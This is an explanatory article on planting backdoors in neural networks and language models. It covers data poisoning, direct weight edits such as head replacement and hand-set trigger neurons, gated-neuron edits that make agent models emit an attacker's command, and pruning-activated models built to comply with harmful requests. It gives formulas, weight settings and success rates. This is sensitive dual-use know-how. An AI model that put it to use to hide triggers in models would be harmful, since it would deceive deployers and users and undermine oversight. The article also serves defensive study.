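# Backdoors written into transformer weights without retraining, and how few poisoned samples can plant one

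## What a backdoor is and where it can be planted

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect. The trigger may be a patch of pixels in the corner of a photograph or a rare word in a sentence. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also lists more diffuse triggers, such as a sentence's syntax or writing style. The hidden behaviour may be a wrong label or, in a model that operates a computer, a harmful command. Whoever plants the backdoor chooses both the trigger and the behaviour. Ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor because their data do not contain the trigger.

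The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, credits Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) with the first backdoor attack through training data, in *BadNets*. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and added to its training set copies of images with one bright pixel in the corner and a false label. The retrained network gave the false label to nearly every digit with the pixel (an error of at most 0.09%), while its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A street-sign detector trained the same way classified a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. They also changed the detector's weights, the numbers that training produces, directly. Some of its neurons fired only on the trigger, and they multiplied those neurons' input weights by 20. After retraining for Swedish signs, the network's accuracy on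 triggered signs was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication. Its accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%.

The digit attack still worked when only 10% of the training images were poisoned, but that is a lot of images. Later research has made backdoors much easier to plant, either by writing them into the weights of a trained model or by poisoning very few samples.

### Measuring a backdoor

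Suppose a model classifies images of the ten digits, and an attacker wants it to label every image that contains the trigger as a 0. A tester has 1,000 images, 100 of each digit. The model labels 950 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 95%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 900 images that do not show a 0, and the model labels 891 of them as 0. The attack success rate is 891/900, or 99%.

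The 100 real zeros are left out of that count because a correct answer on them would look like a success for the attacker. If they were included, a classifier unaffected by the trigger would still score about 10%. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) also leaves out the target class. *Pruning and Malicious Injection* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead makes a triggered copy of every test sample, which raises the baseline to roughly the target class's share of the test set. Including the target class barely changes the score of an attack that almost always succeeds, but it can make a weak attack look more effective.

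A high attack success rate proves little by itself, since a classifier that labels every image 0 scores 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore also report a false positive rate, the share of untriggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. If the model labels 9 of the 900 untriggered images 0, that rate is 1%. They also run the triggered inputs through the model before the attack to see how often it already assigns them to the target class. Clean accuracy should also be compared with its value before the attack. A clean accuracy of 95% is a good result for the attacker if the model started at 95.2%, but a poor one if it started at 99%.

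Models that write text need slightly different counts. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a command line. It defines the attack success rate as the share of runs with the trigger in which the attacker's complete output appears, and the leakage rate as the share of runs without the trigger in which that output appears.

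### Three places to plant one

Planting a backdoor through the training data requires the least access. Anyone who contributes samples to a training set can try it without access to the model or the training code, for instance by publishing text that a web crawler later collects. NIST calls this attack data poisoning and the access it requires training data control. Sometimes the attacker can't choose the labels because someone else assigns them, and NIST notes that such attacks typically need more poisoned samples.

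An attacker who controls the training process can do much more. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who sends a network design and a dataset to an outside trainer and accepts the returned weights if they reach a target accuracy on held-out data. The trainer may add samples, change the learning rate, or even set the returned parameters "by hand". Only the architecture must stay the same, because the customer would notice a change. NIST also counts control of the source code, including the random number generator, as part of controlling the training process.

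An attacker can plant a backdoor in the finished weights by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, before someone deploys it. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker has this write access, which they note a public query interface does not provide. Zeng and colleagues identify two groups who have it in practice: people who upload compressed, fine-tuned or merged copies of a model to public hubs, and company employees with write access to the weights. Many users run the uploaded copies instead of the original release. Such an attacker needs no control over training and, in Zeng and colleagues' setting, none over the software that later surrounds the model.

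Wherever a backdoor is planted, its trigger has to reach the model's input later. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control over both training and test data. The agent attacks loosen this requirement somewhat, because the trigger can be an ordinary string, such as a host name in a tool's output, that may appear without the attacker sending anything.

Where a backdoor is planted also limits how well an attacker can hide the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned samples. To plant such a backdoor, the training procedure must learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule too hard for anyone to learn cannot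 be planted this way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which in practice someone has to find first. It concerns recovering the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. It does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has crafted around the secret, or an attacker who writes to the weights directly and can store a secret key there.

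### The parts of a transformer

Most of the weight-level attacks target transformers, the architecture behind large language models and many image classifiers. The description here follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or, for images, small squares of the picture. An embedding turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. A layer makes two additions at position $i$, one from its attention heads and one from its feed-forward network (FFN):

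$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \text{head}_h, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

An attention head moves information between positions. Its output at position $i$ is

$$\text{head} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O,$$

where the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. They come from comparing $x_i W_Q$ with $x_j W_K$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ thus settle which positions the head draws on, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it carries over. The restriction to $j \le i$ applies to models that generate text; in many classifiers a head draws on all positions.

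The feed-forward network works on each position separately and is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_u g(\langle x, w_u^{\text{in}} \rangle)\, w_u^{\text{out}}.$$

The input weights $w_u^{\text{in}}$ act as a pattern detector. The function $g$ turns the strength of the match into an activation, and the neuron adds its output vector $w_u^{\text{out}}$, scaled by that activation, to the stream. Many current language models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights. One set forms a gate. When its score is strongly negative, the gate falls to almost zero and the neuron adds almost nothing. A neuron receives only the stream at its own position, so a trigger earlier in the text can activate it only if attention heads in previous layers have carried the information forward to that position. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel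 between components across layers and positions.

Layer normalisation keeps a vector's entries in a steady range by subtracting their mean, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Early transformers normalised the output of each block, while modern ones normalise its input, and some, such as Llama 2, don't subtract the mean. Because the mean and standard deviation depend on every entry, tampering with one part of a vector also changes the rest of it after normalisation. An attack that replaces a whole head has to account for this.

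Finally, the output layer multiplies the last stream vector by a matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or logit, for each possible token or class. The highest logit corresponds to the model's most probable answer. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one contribution from every head and every neuron. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 7.5 and the attacker's class has 2.0. A single component that adds 6 to the attacker's class raises its logit to 8.0 and changes the answer. Many models normalise the stream once more just before this step, so the effect of the malicious contribution depends on its size relative to everything else in the stream. The attacker therefore needs to build one component that adds almost nothing to the logit of the attacker's class on ordinary inputs but a large amount when the trigger is present.

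Attackers can use pruning methods to find room for that component. Pruning removes weights, neurons or heads that contribute little to a model's performance. Zhao and colleagues remove each head in turn and measure the remaining accuracy. Zeng and colleagues look for dormant neurons, which can be suppressed with little change to the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. A neuron with small weights or a small activation does not necessarily qualify. Defenders instead prune neurons that stay inactive on clean data, hoping that the backdoor is among them.

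### Degrees of "retraining-free"

Several of these attacks are called "retraining-free", meaning that the attacker does not train the target model again. Attacks with this label require quite different amounts of work. Zhou and colleagues write that model editing usually does not require retraining the whole model, yet they count fine-tuning on poisoned data among its common forms.

Zhao and colleagues train a separate single-head transformer for up to 100 passes over a mix of clean and triggered samples, then insert it into the target in place of a pruned head. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step adjustment of weights to reduce error, takes place outside the target.

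Zeng and colleagues solve for the new weights in closed form, using equations rather than gradient descent. They still need to run the target model on example inputs and record its internal vectors. An optional refinement then applies a few hundred gradient steps to only the handful of edited neurons. The success rates they emphasize come from this refined version, which does involve a little training of the target model.

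In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads another network's weights and writes new ones from a plain-language instruction. Researchers at MIT introduced the term on 2 November 2026, according to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026). *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes their best-known demonstration, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the game Breakout. It did so in one reply, without tools, and the network scored 517 points, against 25 for a conventionally trained network of the same design. Wang and colleagues applied the method to backdoors. Their language model received the target's weights and an instruction but no task examples, and it could neither run the target nor compute gradients. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues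 gave Claude agents the same kind of task. The agents edited models that handle both images and text, and also helped design the trigger.

### Counting the change

If $k$ of $n$ training samples are poisoned, the poison count is $k$ and the poison fraction is $k/n$. In a set of 60,000 images, a fraction of 10% means 6,000 poisoned images, while a single poisoned image is a fraction of 0.0017%. A larger dataset protects the model if an attack needs a fixed fraction, because the attacker must supply more samples, but not if it needs a fixed count. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports evidence for a fixed count. It found that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. *Provable one-poison backdoor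 attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned sample is enough for these models under stated conditions.

Changes to weights are also hard to compare because papers count them in different units. Wang and colleagues count individual parameters, and one of their successful edits changed 119,300 of them, or 0.02% of a language model with about half a billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues count neurons and report success with seven. Each of these neurons consists of three vectors as long as the residual stream, so at a typical width of 4,096, seven neurons contain about 86,000 parameters. The two edits are therefore closer in size than the reported counts suggest.

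An attacker can plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly or by poisoning its training data, which changes the weights through training. For both methods, the question is how small a change is enough. Both kinds of attack also target what ordinary data barely use. Zeng and colleagues edit neurons that hardly affect the model's output on ordinary inputs, and Peinemann and colleagues place their one poisoned sample along a direction in which the clean data barely extend.

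## Pruning an attention head and putting a malicious one in its place

Large networks have spare capacity, so an attacker can remove a narrow part of one and put a small trigger detector in its place. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proposed this for image classifiers already in use, in *Subnet Replacement*. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) tested it more widely in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*. The attack on attention heads applies the same idea to transformers.

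### Subnet replacement

Qi and colleagues worked with convolutional networks, in which each layer computes multiple feature maps, or channels. Their subnet is a narrow chain through the network, often just one channel per layer, that outputs a single number. The attacker trains this chain separately to output 0 on clean images and a large value $a$, such as 20, on images with the trigger. The attacker then writes it over a chain of the same shape in the target model and sets every weight between the chain and the rest of the network to zero. Finally, the attacker connects the chain's output to the target class with weight 1 and to all other classes with weight 0. The chain then adds about $a$ to the target class's logit when the image contains the trigger, and about 0 otherwise.

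The attacker needs to know the architecture and have a few unlabelled images similar to the training data. The attacker doesn't need to know the values of the target's weights, because the chain to overwrite is chosen arbitrarily. This makes the attack easy to repeat on many models, but the attacker sometimes overwrites a chain the model needs. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the median success rate was above 99% for every architecture, but the median loss of clean accuracy depended heavily on the network's width. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the wide VGG-16 lost 0.24 percentage points and the compact MobileNet-V2 lost 9.37. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they lost 1.28 and 13.56 points.

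Chains this thin do not work well in transformers, because attention keeps mixing information between positions. *DF-LoGiT* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem by testing a related attack on DeiT-Small, an image transformer. That attack, from *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues), sets one neuron per layer by hand. Its success rate was 0%, and clean accuracy fell from 79.83% to 2.12%.

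### Making room for the new head

Zhao and colleagues call their attack Head-wise Pruning and Malicious Injection (HPMI). They insert a complete transformer with one attention head per layer, which is wider than a chain of single neurons. They call this whole transformer the malicious head. It fills a strip of the target model from the input to the output layer.

ViT-B, an image classifier with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, has a residual stream of 768 numbers per token, or 64 per head. Normally this division means little outside the attention block, because every head reads all 768 numbers and the matrix $W_O$ spreads its output over all of them. HPMI uses the division to separate one slice of the model from the rest. The attacker picks a head number $i$ and removes head $i$ from every layer, along with the matching 64 entries of the token embeddings, the position vectors and the residual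 stream, and the matching part of each feed-forward network. The head number must be the same in every layer so that the slice's output in one layer becomes its input in the next.

Separating the strip from the rest changes many more weights than the strip itself uses. In a 768 × 768 matrix, the strip keeps a 64 × 64 block, the other heads keep a 704 × 704 block, and all the weights linking the two blocks must be zero. The attacker therefore overwrites $768^2 - 704^2 = 94{,}208$ weights, or 16% of the matrix, to install 4,096 useful ones. By comparison, the edit by Wang and colleagues described earlier changed 0.02% of its target's parameters.

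To choose $i$, the attacker removes each head number in turn and picks the one whose removal lowers validation accuracy least. On CIFAR-10, removing ViT-B's third head lowered accuracy by 4.97 points, while removing its fifth lowered it by 24.37.

Even a loss of 4.97 points is large for the least important head, probably because HPMI removes more than the head. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts two ways of pruning. Earlier work set only a head's attention weights to zero, so information could still bypass the head through the residual connection. The other way, which HPMI uses in every layer, blocks this route by also setting the head's share of the residual connection to zero. As a result, ViT-B loses a twelfth of its residual stream.

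Layer normalisation would connect the strip to the rest again, because it uses a mean and a standard deviation taken over the whole vector. Suppose the other heads' entries are $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and the strip's two entries are $(5, -5)$. The mean of all six is 0 and their standard deviation is 3, so normalisation shrinks the other heads' entries to a third of their size. Without the strip, their standard deviation would be 1 and they would stay as they are. Zhao and colleagues therefore normalise three segments separately, namely the entries before the strip, the strip itself and the entries after it:

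$$\widetilde{\text{LN}}(x) = \big(\text{LN}(x_{<i});\ \text{LN}(x_{i});\ \text{LN}(x_{>i})\big).$$

### Training and inserting it

The attacker next trains the replacement $G$, a transformer with as many layers as the target but only one head in each. A fixed output layer $f$ turns its final vector into a single number. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(G(x)) - 0\big)^2 + \big(f(G(\tilde{x})) - a\big)^2\Big],$$

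where $x$ is a clean input and $\tilde{x}$ is an input with the trigger. Class labels play no part in this, since $G$ only has to tell triggered inputs from clean ones. In the main experiments Zhao and colleagues used 20% of the target's original training data and put the trigger on half of it. They stopped before the full 100 passes if the loss on validation data fell below 0.1.

The attacker then copies $G$ into the strip and connects its output to the target class. Zhao and colleagues' theorem describes the effect on the logits. Let $p_1, \dots, p_C$ be the logits of the pruned model, in which the strip is empty, and let $\tilde{p}_1, \dots, \tilde{p}_C$ be the logits after insertion. For a triggered input and target class $\hat{y}$,

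$$\tilde{p}_{\hat{y}} = p_{\hat{y}} + a, \qquad \tilde{p}_y = p_y \ \text{ for all } y \neq \hat{y}.$$

The stream after layer $l$ consists of the strip $s_l$ and the rest, $r_l$. The proof shows, layer by layer, that $s_l$ is exactly what $G$ would compute alone and that $r_l$ is exactly what the pruned model would compute.

This holds at the input because the attacker copied $G$'s embedding and position vectors into the strip and left the rest unchanged. If it holds after layer $l-1$, it also holds after layer $l$. Head $i$ reads only $s_{l-1}$ and has $G$'s weights, so its output is the same as in $G$. The other heads read only $r_{l-1}$. No weight in the output projection or the feed-forward network links the two parts, the parts have separate means and standard deviations, and the residual connection adds entry by entry.

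After the last layer $L$, each logit is a weighted sum of stream entries plus a constant $b_y$. Write $w_y$ for the weights that class $y$ gives to the rest of the stream and $v_y$ for those it gives to the strip. Then

$$\tilde{p}_y = \langle r_L, w_y \rangle + b_y + \langle s_L, v_y \rangle = p_y + \langle s_L, v_y \rangle.$$

The attacker sets $v_y = 0$ for every class except the target, so the other logits do not change. For the target class, the last term is $f(G(\tilde{x})) = a$, which proves the theorem.

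On a clean input the same term is 0, and the logits equal the pruned model's. Training reaches 0 and $a$ only approximately. A loss of 0.1 allows a root-mean-square error of up to $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$ on either kind of input. An error of that size changes the answer only when the target class is almost tied for first place.

### How large the added logit must be

The attack succeeds on an input if $a$ is larger than the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit, $g = \max_y p_y - p_{\hat{y}}$. If the pruned model assigns a cat picture a logit of 9 for "cat" and 3 for the target class "automobile", the gap is 6, so any $a$ above 6 changes the answer to "automobile".

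The gap differs from input to input. Zhao and colleagues assume that it follows a normal distribution, take a chosen percentile of that distribution, add an offset $k \geq 0$ and round up:

$$a = \lceil q_\tau + k \rceil.$$

Suppose the gaps have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Their 99th percentile is then about 9.5, so with $k = 0$ the attacker sets $a = 10$, which is enough for 99.6% of inputs. If the attacker uses the 95th percentile instead, which is about 8.5, then $a = 9$ is enough for 97.7%.

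A much larger $a$ would work on nearly every input, but it would also make the model suspiciously confident. For the cat picture, $a = 10$ puts "automobile" 4 ahead of "cat", a probability of about 98% if only these two classes matter. With $a = 20$, the lead is 14 and the probability is above 99.9999%. Some defences flag predictions that stay this certain when the input changes, so Zhao and colleagues aim for the smallest value that works.

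### Measured success and accuracy

Zhao and colleagues tested three image transformers on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. They also tested two sizes of the text model BERT on classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) and sorting news items by topic (AG News). The image trigger in the table is a patch of random noise, and the text trigger is one or three rare words. Changes are in percentage points relative to the original model.

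| Model and data | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy after the attack | Change from pruning alone | Change from the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 93.45% | −4.97 | −5.03 |
| ViT-L, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 97.89% | −0.20 | −0.29 |
| DeiT-B, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 96.02% | −2.16 | −2.16 |
| ViT-B, GTSRB | 100% | 98.74% | +3.14 | +3.14 |
| ViT-L, GTSRB | 100% | 99.54% | +4.18 | +4.18 |
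| DeiT-B, GTSRB | 100% | 99.63% | +2.98 | +2.99 |
| BERT-B, SST-2 | 99.67% | 91.38% | −1.70 | −1.53 |
| BERT-M, SST-2 | 100% | 80.51% | −9.72 | −10.70 |
| BERT-B, AG News | 99.89% | 91.05% | −2.72 | −1.21 |
| BERT-M, AG News | 100% | 83.24% | −7.93 | −9.02 |

A second image trigger, a cartoon figure blended faintly over the whole picture, gave almost the same accuracy. Its success rate on ViT-L with CIFAR-10 was 99.55%, the lowest in any test. These rates also count samples already in the target class, so the baseline on SST-2, where the target is "positive", is about 50%.

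Most of the lost accuracy comes from pruning. Zhao and colleagues report that inserting the head lowers accuracy by less than a further 1%, but the drop was slightly larger, 1.09 points, for BERT-M on AG News. For BERT-B on the same data, accuracy was 1.51 points higher with the malicious head than with an empty strip. If the head output 0 on every clean input, inserting it would change nothing. Imperfect training or variation between runs could explain the differences.

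Zhao and colleagues call the accuracy loss negligible, which is true of ViT-L but not of every model. ViT-B's error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from about 1.5% to 6.6%, and BERT-M's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 91.2% to 80.5%. Anyone who checked these models against their published accuracy would notice the drop. The loss tends to be smaller in models with more heads, since the strip takes up an eighth of BERT-M but a sixteenth of ViT-L. But the number of heads doesn't fully explain the loss, because ViT-B lost more than twice as much accuracy on CIFAR-10 as DeiT-B, which also has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

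The gains on GTSRB are odd, because removing part of a model rarely improves it by three or four points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models had more parameters than they needed. Another possible reason is that the original models had a lot of room for improvement, since they had reached only 95.4% to 96.6% after five passes of fine-tuning.

The attack needs little data. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set instead of 20%, the success rate on ViT-B was still 100% and clean accuracy was 93.04%. Zhao and colleagues also trained a malicious head on traffic signs only and inserted it into the CIFAR-10 model. It reached 100% success and 93.43% clean accuracy, presumably because a noise patch looks much the same on a traffic sign as on a photograph of a cat. They call this attack data-free, but the attacker still needs images of some kind to train the head, and validation data for the target's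 own task to choose which head to remove. They list a data-free version as future work in their conclusion.

### Is it retraining-free, and was it the first?

HPMI doesn't require retraining the target model, but the attacker still has to train the malicious head. The attacker may be able to reuse that head. It only detects the trigger, so the attacker can connect it to any class, and it should work in other models of the same shape if $a$ is large enough for their logit gaps.

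The claim that HPMI leaves the architecture unchanged is harder to defend. The numbers of layers, heads and stream entries stay the same, but HPMI replaces one normalisation of the whole vector with three separate ones. No choice of the learned scale and shift can reproduce that change, so the attacker has to alter the code that runs the model as well as its weights. Cao and colleagues treat changes to parameters and changes to architecture as different kinds of attack, and Zhao and colleagues' own threat model rules out changes to architecture. If a user loaded the altered weights into standard code, the backdoor might still work, but the strip and the other heads would affect each other and the proof would no longer apply.

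Zhao and colleagues also present HPMI as the first retraining-free backdoor attack on transformers. At least three earlier attacks count against this:

- Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, tampered with the tokenizer, the component that turns text into tokens. By swapping entries in its dictionary, they could make the model receive "popular" where the text had "unpopular". The model's weights stayed the same.
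- Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor in Seconds*, added a lookup table to image transformers. When a patch at a set position matches the trigger, the table replaces the representation of the whole image with that of an image from the target class. On ViT with CIFAR-10 this succeeded every time and cost at most 0.68 points of accuracy, but it adds a component to the model.
- BadEdit (2024) planted backdoors in language models by rewriting associations stored in their feed-forward weights.

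BadEdit is the clearest counterexample to HPMI's broader claim of novelty, since it changes weights without changing the architecture. HPMI's narrower contribution is to replace a head through all the layers and provide a theorem about the logits.

A later attack by Shen and colleagues meets the conditions that HPMI does not. It uses no data, trains nothing and leaves the architecture unchanged. They reserve single entries of the stream, rather than a strip, at the class token, the extra token that an image transformer uses to classify the image. They compute the trigger from the weights of a head in the first layer so that the head responds strongly to it, and edit the head to store its response in a reserved entry. In the middle layers, they reduce the weights that write to that entry almost to zero, and the residual connection carries the signal through unchanged. A single neuron in the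 last layer reads the entry and pushes the stream towards the target class.

On ImageNet, this attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images with both ViT-B and DeiT-Small. It reduced clean accuracy by 1.32 points on ViT-B and 0.47 points on DeiT-Small, and the edit took about three milliseconds. These losses are not directly comparable with HPMI's because the datasets differ, but they suggest that a backdoor needs far fewer weights than a whole strip. The attacker has less freedom than with HPMI because the trigger must match the weights of the chosen head, whereas an HPMI attacker chooses the trigger first and trains a head to detect it.

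### When the user does the pruning

In HPMI the attacker prunes the model to make room for a backdoor, but in other attacks the user activates the harmful behaviour by pruning the model, which people often do to save memory. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), Tian, Suya and colleagues built image classifiers that appeared free of backdoors at full size, even to the best detection methods of the time. The classifiers responded to the trigger after pruning or after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits.

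Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, did something similar with language models. Pruning tools score each weight's importance and remove the weights with the lowest scores. A common score, called Wanda, multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of the input it acts on. An attacker can compute such scores before releasing the model. The researchers first trained harmful behaviour into the half of the weights with the highest scores, then trained the 1% to 5% with the lowest scores to cancel it out. The full model behaves normally because both sets of weights are active. Pruning removes more than 99% of the second set in most cases, and the harmful behaviour appears.

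They tested three pruning methods offered by vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Before pruning, the altered Qwen2.5-7B complied with 9.3% of harmful requests, compared with 7.7% for the original. After the simplest method removed the smallest 20% of each model's weights, the altered model complied with 95.7% and the original with 8.0%. When the aim was instead to get a brand name into the answers of Llama3.1-8B, the success rate ranged from 4.7% to 98.8%, depending on the pruning method and settings. The lowest rates came with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes.

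Egashira and colleagues found no complete defence. In one pruned Qwen model, restoring exactly the weights that had cancelled the behaviour would reduce harmful compliance from 93.0% to 14.0%. A user who has only the altered model must guess which weights those were, and restoring the guessed weights reduced the rate only to 75.3%. Further training on refusal examples brought the rate close to zero within five steps, but the user has to know which behaviour to correct.

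Egashira and colleagues' models need no trigger in the input once someone has pruned them, so they are not backdoors in the sense used here. Other attacks require both pruning and a trigger. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) tests this combination on image classifiers and question-answering language models. In *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the trigger works only when the software discards some of the image tokens to save computation, leaving the weights unchanged. In all of these attacks, the attacker trains the target model itself before releasing it, so none is retraining-free. Still, a downloaded model that passes every test at full size may behave differently once compressed. Tian and colleagues recommend running security tests on the version that will actually be used.

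## Setting a few neurons by hand

The head-replacement attack trains a small transformer only to detect a trigger. When the trigger is a fixed patch of pixels, one neuron can detect it, and the attacker can calculate that neuron's weights with simple arithmetic.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the trigger is a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in one corner. The attacker takes a neuron in the first layer with a ReLU activation, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. The neuron gets a weight of 1 on each of the nine trigger pixels, a weight of 0 on all others, and a bias (a constant added to the sum) of −8.5:

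$$r(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{n=1}^{9} x_n - 8.5\Big).$$

If all nine pixels are white, the sum is 9 and the neuron outputs 0.5. If any are black, the sum is at most 8 and the output is 0. With an outgoing weight of 20 to the attacker's class, the neuron adds 10 to that class's logit when the trigger is present. That would be enough to change the answer in the earlier cat picture example, where the gap between the logits was 6.

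The bias determines how exact the match must be. This neuron fires whenever the nine pixels together fall short of pure white by less than 0.5, so a very light grey square works too. An ordinary photograph with a bright corner would also activate it, which makes a plain white square a poor trigger for some datasets. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) used a blue square for images of house numbers because some of those images were already white in that corner.

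### Carrying the signal through a whole network

In a deep network, the detector's output still has to get through all the later layers. Hong and colleagues worked out how to get it through in trained image classifiers. They started from the fact that single neurons can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, a neuron with two weights of 1 computes AND if its bias is −1.5 and OR if its bias is −0.5. A neuron with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 computes NOT. The nine-pixel detector is an AND gate with nine inputs. These gates can be combined into any logical rule, so an attacker could in principle write any trigger condition into an untrained network.

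A trained network is harder to edit because its neurons already contribute to the answers. Hong and colleagues look for neurons that they can silence without losing accuracy on a small sample of images, and pick those that already react somewhat differently to triggered images. They fit one normal curve to a neuron's activations on clean images and another to those on triggered images, and define the neuron's separation as one minus the area of their overlap. They then scale up the weights that connect the chosen neurons from layer to layer until the separation exceeds 0.99, and finally raise the weights from the last of these neurons to the target class.

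Convolutional layers need a different edit. A convolutional filter responds strongly to patches that resemble it, so the attacker inserts a filter with the same pattern as the trigger. The attacker then uses the average difference between the layer's outputs on triggered and clean images as the pattern for a filter in the next layer. For deeper networks, Hong and colleagues leave the convolutional layers unchanged and adjust the trigger to cause a large difference at the layer where their edits begin.

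They also protect the edit against fine-tuning. If a chosen neuron's activations on clean images have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they set its bias to about $-\mu - k\sigma$, so that it outputs 0 on most clean images. A ReLU neuron that outputs 0 passes back no gradient, so further training on clean images barely changes the weights that feed into it. The benefit was modest, since five passes of fine-tuning still lowered the success rate of the handcrafted backdoors by up to about 11 points, compared with up to 16 points for backdoors planted by poisoning.

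Across four datasets, the attack succeeded on at least 96% of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by up to about three points. It needed 50 to 250 sample images. On CIFAR-10, it reached a 100% success rate with 50 images, whereas a poisoning attack needed at least 1,000 poisoned images to do about as well. The edit took a few minutes on a laptop for small networks and an hour for a face-recognition network.

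In 2024, Cao and colleagues removed the need for sample images. Their backdoor is a path with one neuron per layer, and its first neuron is a general version of the nine-pixel detector. Let $T$ be the set of trigger pixels, $\delta_n$ the trigger's value at pixel $n$, and $w_n$ the neuron's weight on that pixel. The attacker sets all other input weights to 0 and the bias to

$$b = \lambda - \sum_{n \in T} w_n \delta_n.$$

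The neuron then outputs exactly $\lambda$ on every triggered image. In the nine-pixel example, $\lambda$ is 0.5. The attacker chooses where the trigger goes and computes its pattern from the weights, with the highest possible pixel value where $w_n$ is positive and the lowest elsewhere. As a result, a clean image $x$ activates the neuron only if

$$\sum_{n \in T} |w_n (x_n - \delta_n)| < \lambda,$$

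that is, if it already looks almost exactly like the trigger at those pixels. If pixel values were independent and uniformly distributed, the chance of this for a trigger of 16 pixels, with $\lambda = 1$ and weights of at least 1 in size, would be at most about three in a billion. Real pixels tend to resemble their neighbours, so this figure says little about photographs. Cao and colleagues' tests are better evidence. In ten combinations of model and dataset, only one clean test image activated the path.

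Each later neuron on the path takes input only from the one before it and multiplies the signal by a constant. By default, the path adds 100 to the target class's logit and subtracts 100 from every other class's logit. This is far more than the attack needs, and it makes the model extremely confident in the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid such overconfidence when they replaced heads. The attack succeeded every time in all ten combinations. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 2.68 points, for ResNet-101 on ImageNet. That loss comes from the neurons the attacker overwrote, because when the path is inactive, the model gives exactly the same output as it would with those neurons removed.

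Cao and colleagues left transformers to future work, and their attack failed completely when it was later tested on an image transformer. But editing the last layer of a transformer can be enough to plant a backdoor, because attention heads already carry information about the trigger forward, so the attacker doesn't have to build a path through every layer.

### Gated neurons in the last layer

Lazarus, which Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published in November 2026, takes this approach. It edits only the last feed-forward layer of a language model that acts as an agent. The attacker wants the model to write a particular short command, called the payload, when the trigger appears in its context. The payload is several tokens long, and the model must produce them in the right order.

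A gated neuron has three weight vectors, called gate, up and down. If $h$ is the normalised input to the layer, the neuron's activation is

$$a(h) = \text{silu}(\langle w^g, h\rangle)\,\langle w^u, h\rangle, \qquad \text{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and it adds $a(h)\,w^d$ to the residual stream. The gate score $\langle w^g, h\rangle$ switches the neuron on or off, and the up score $\langle w^u, h\rangle$ scales its output.

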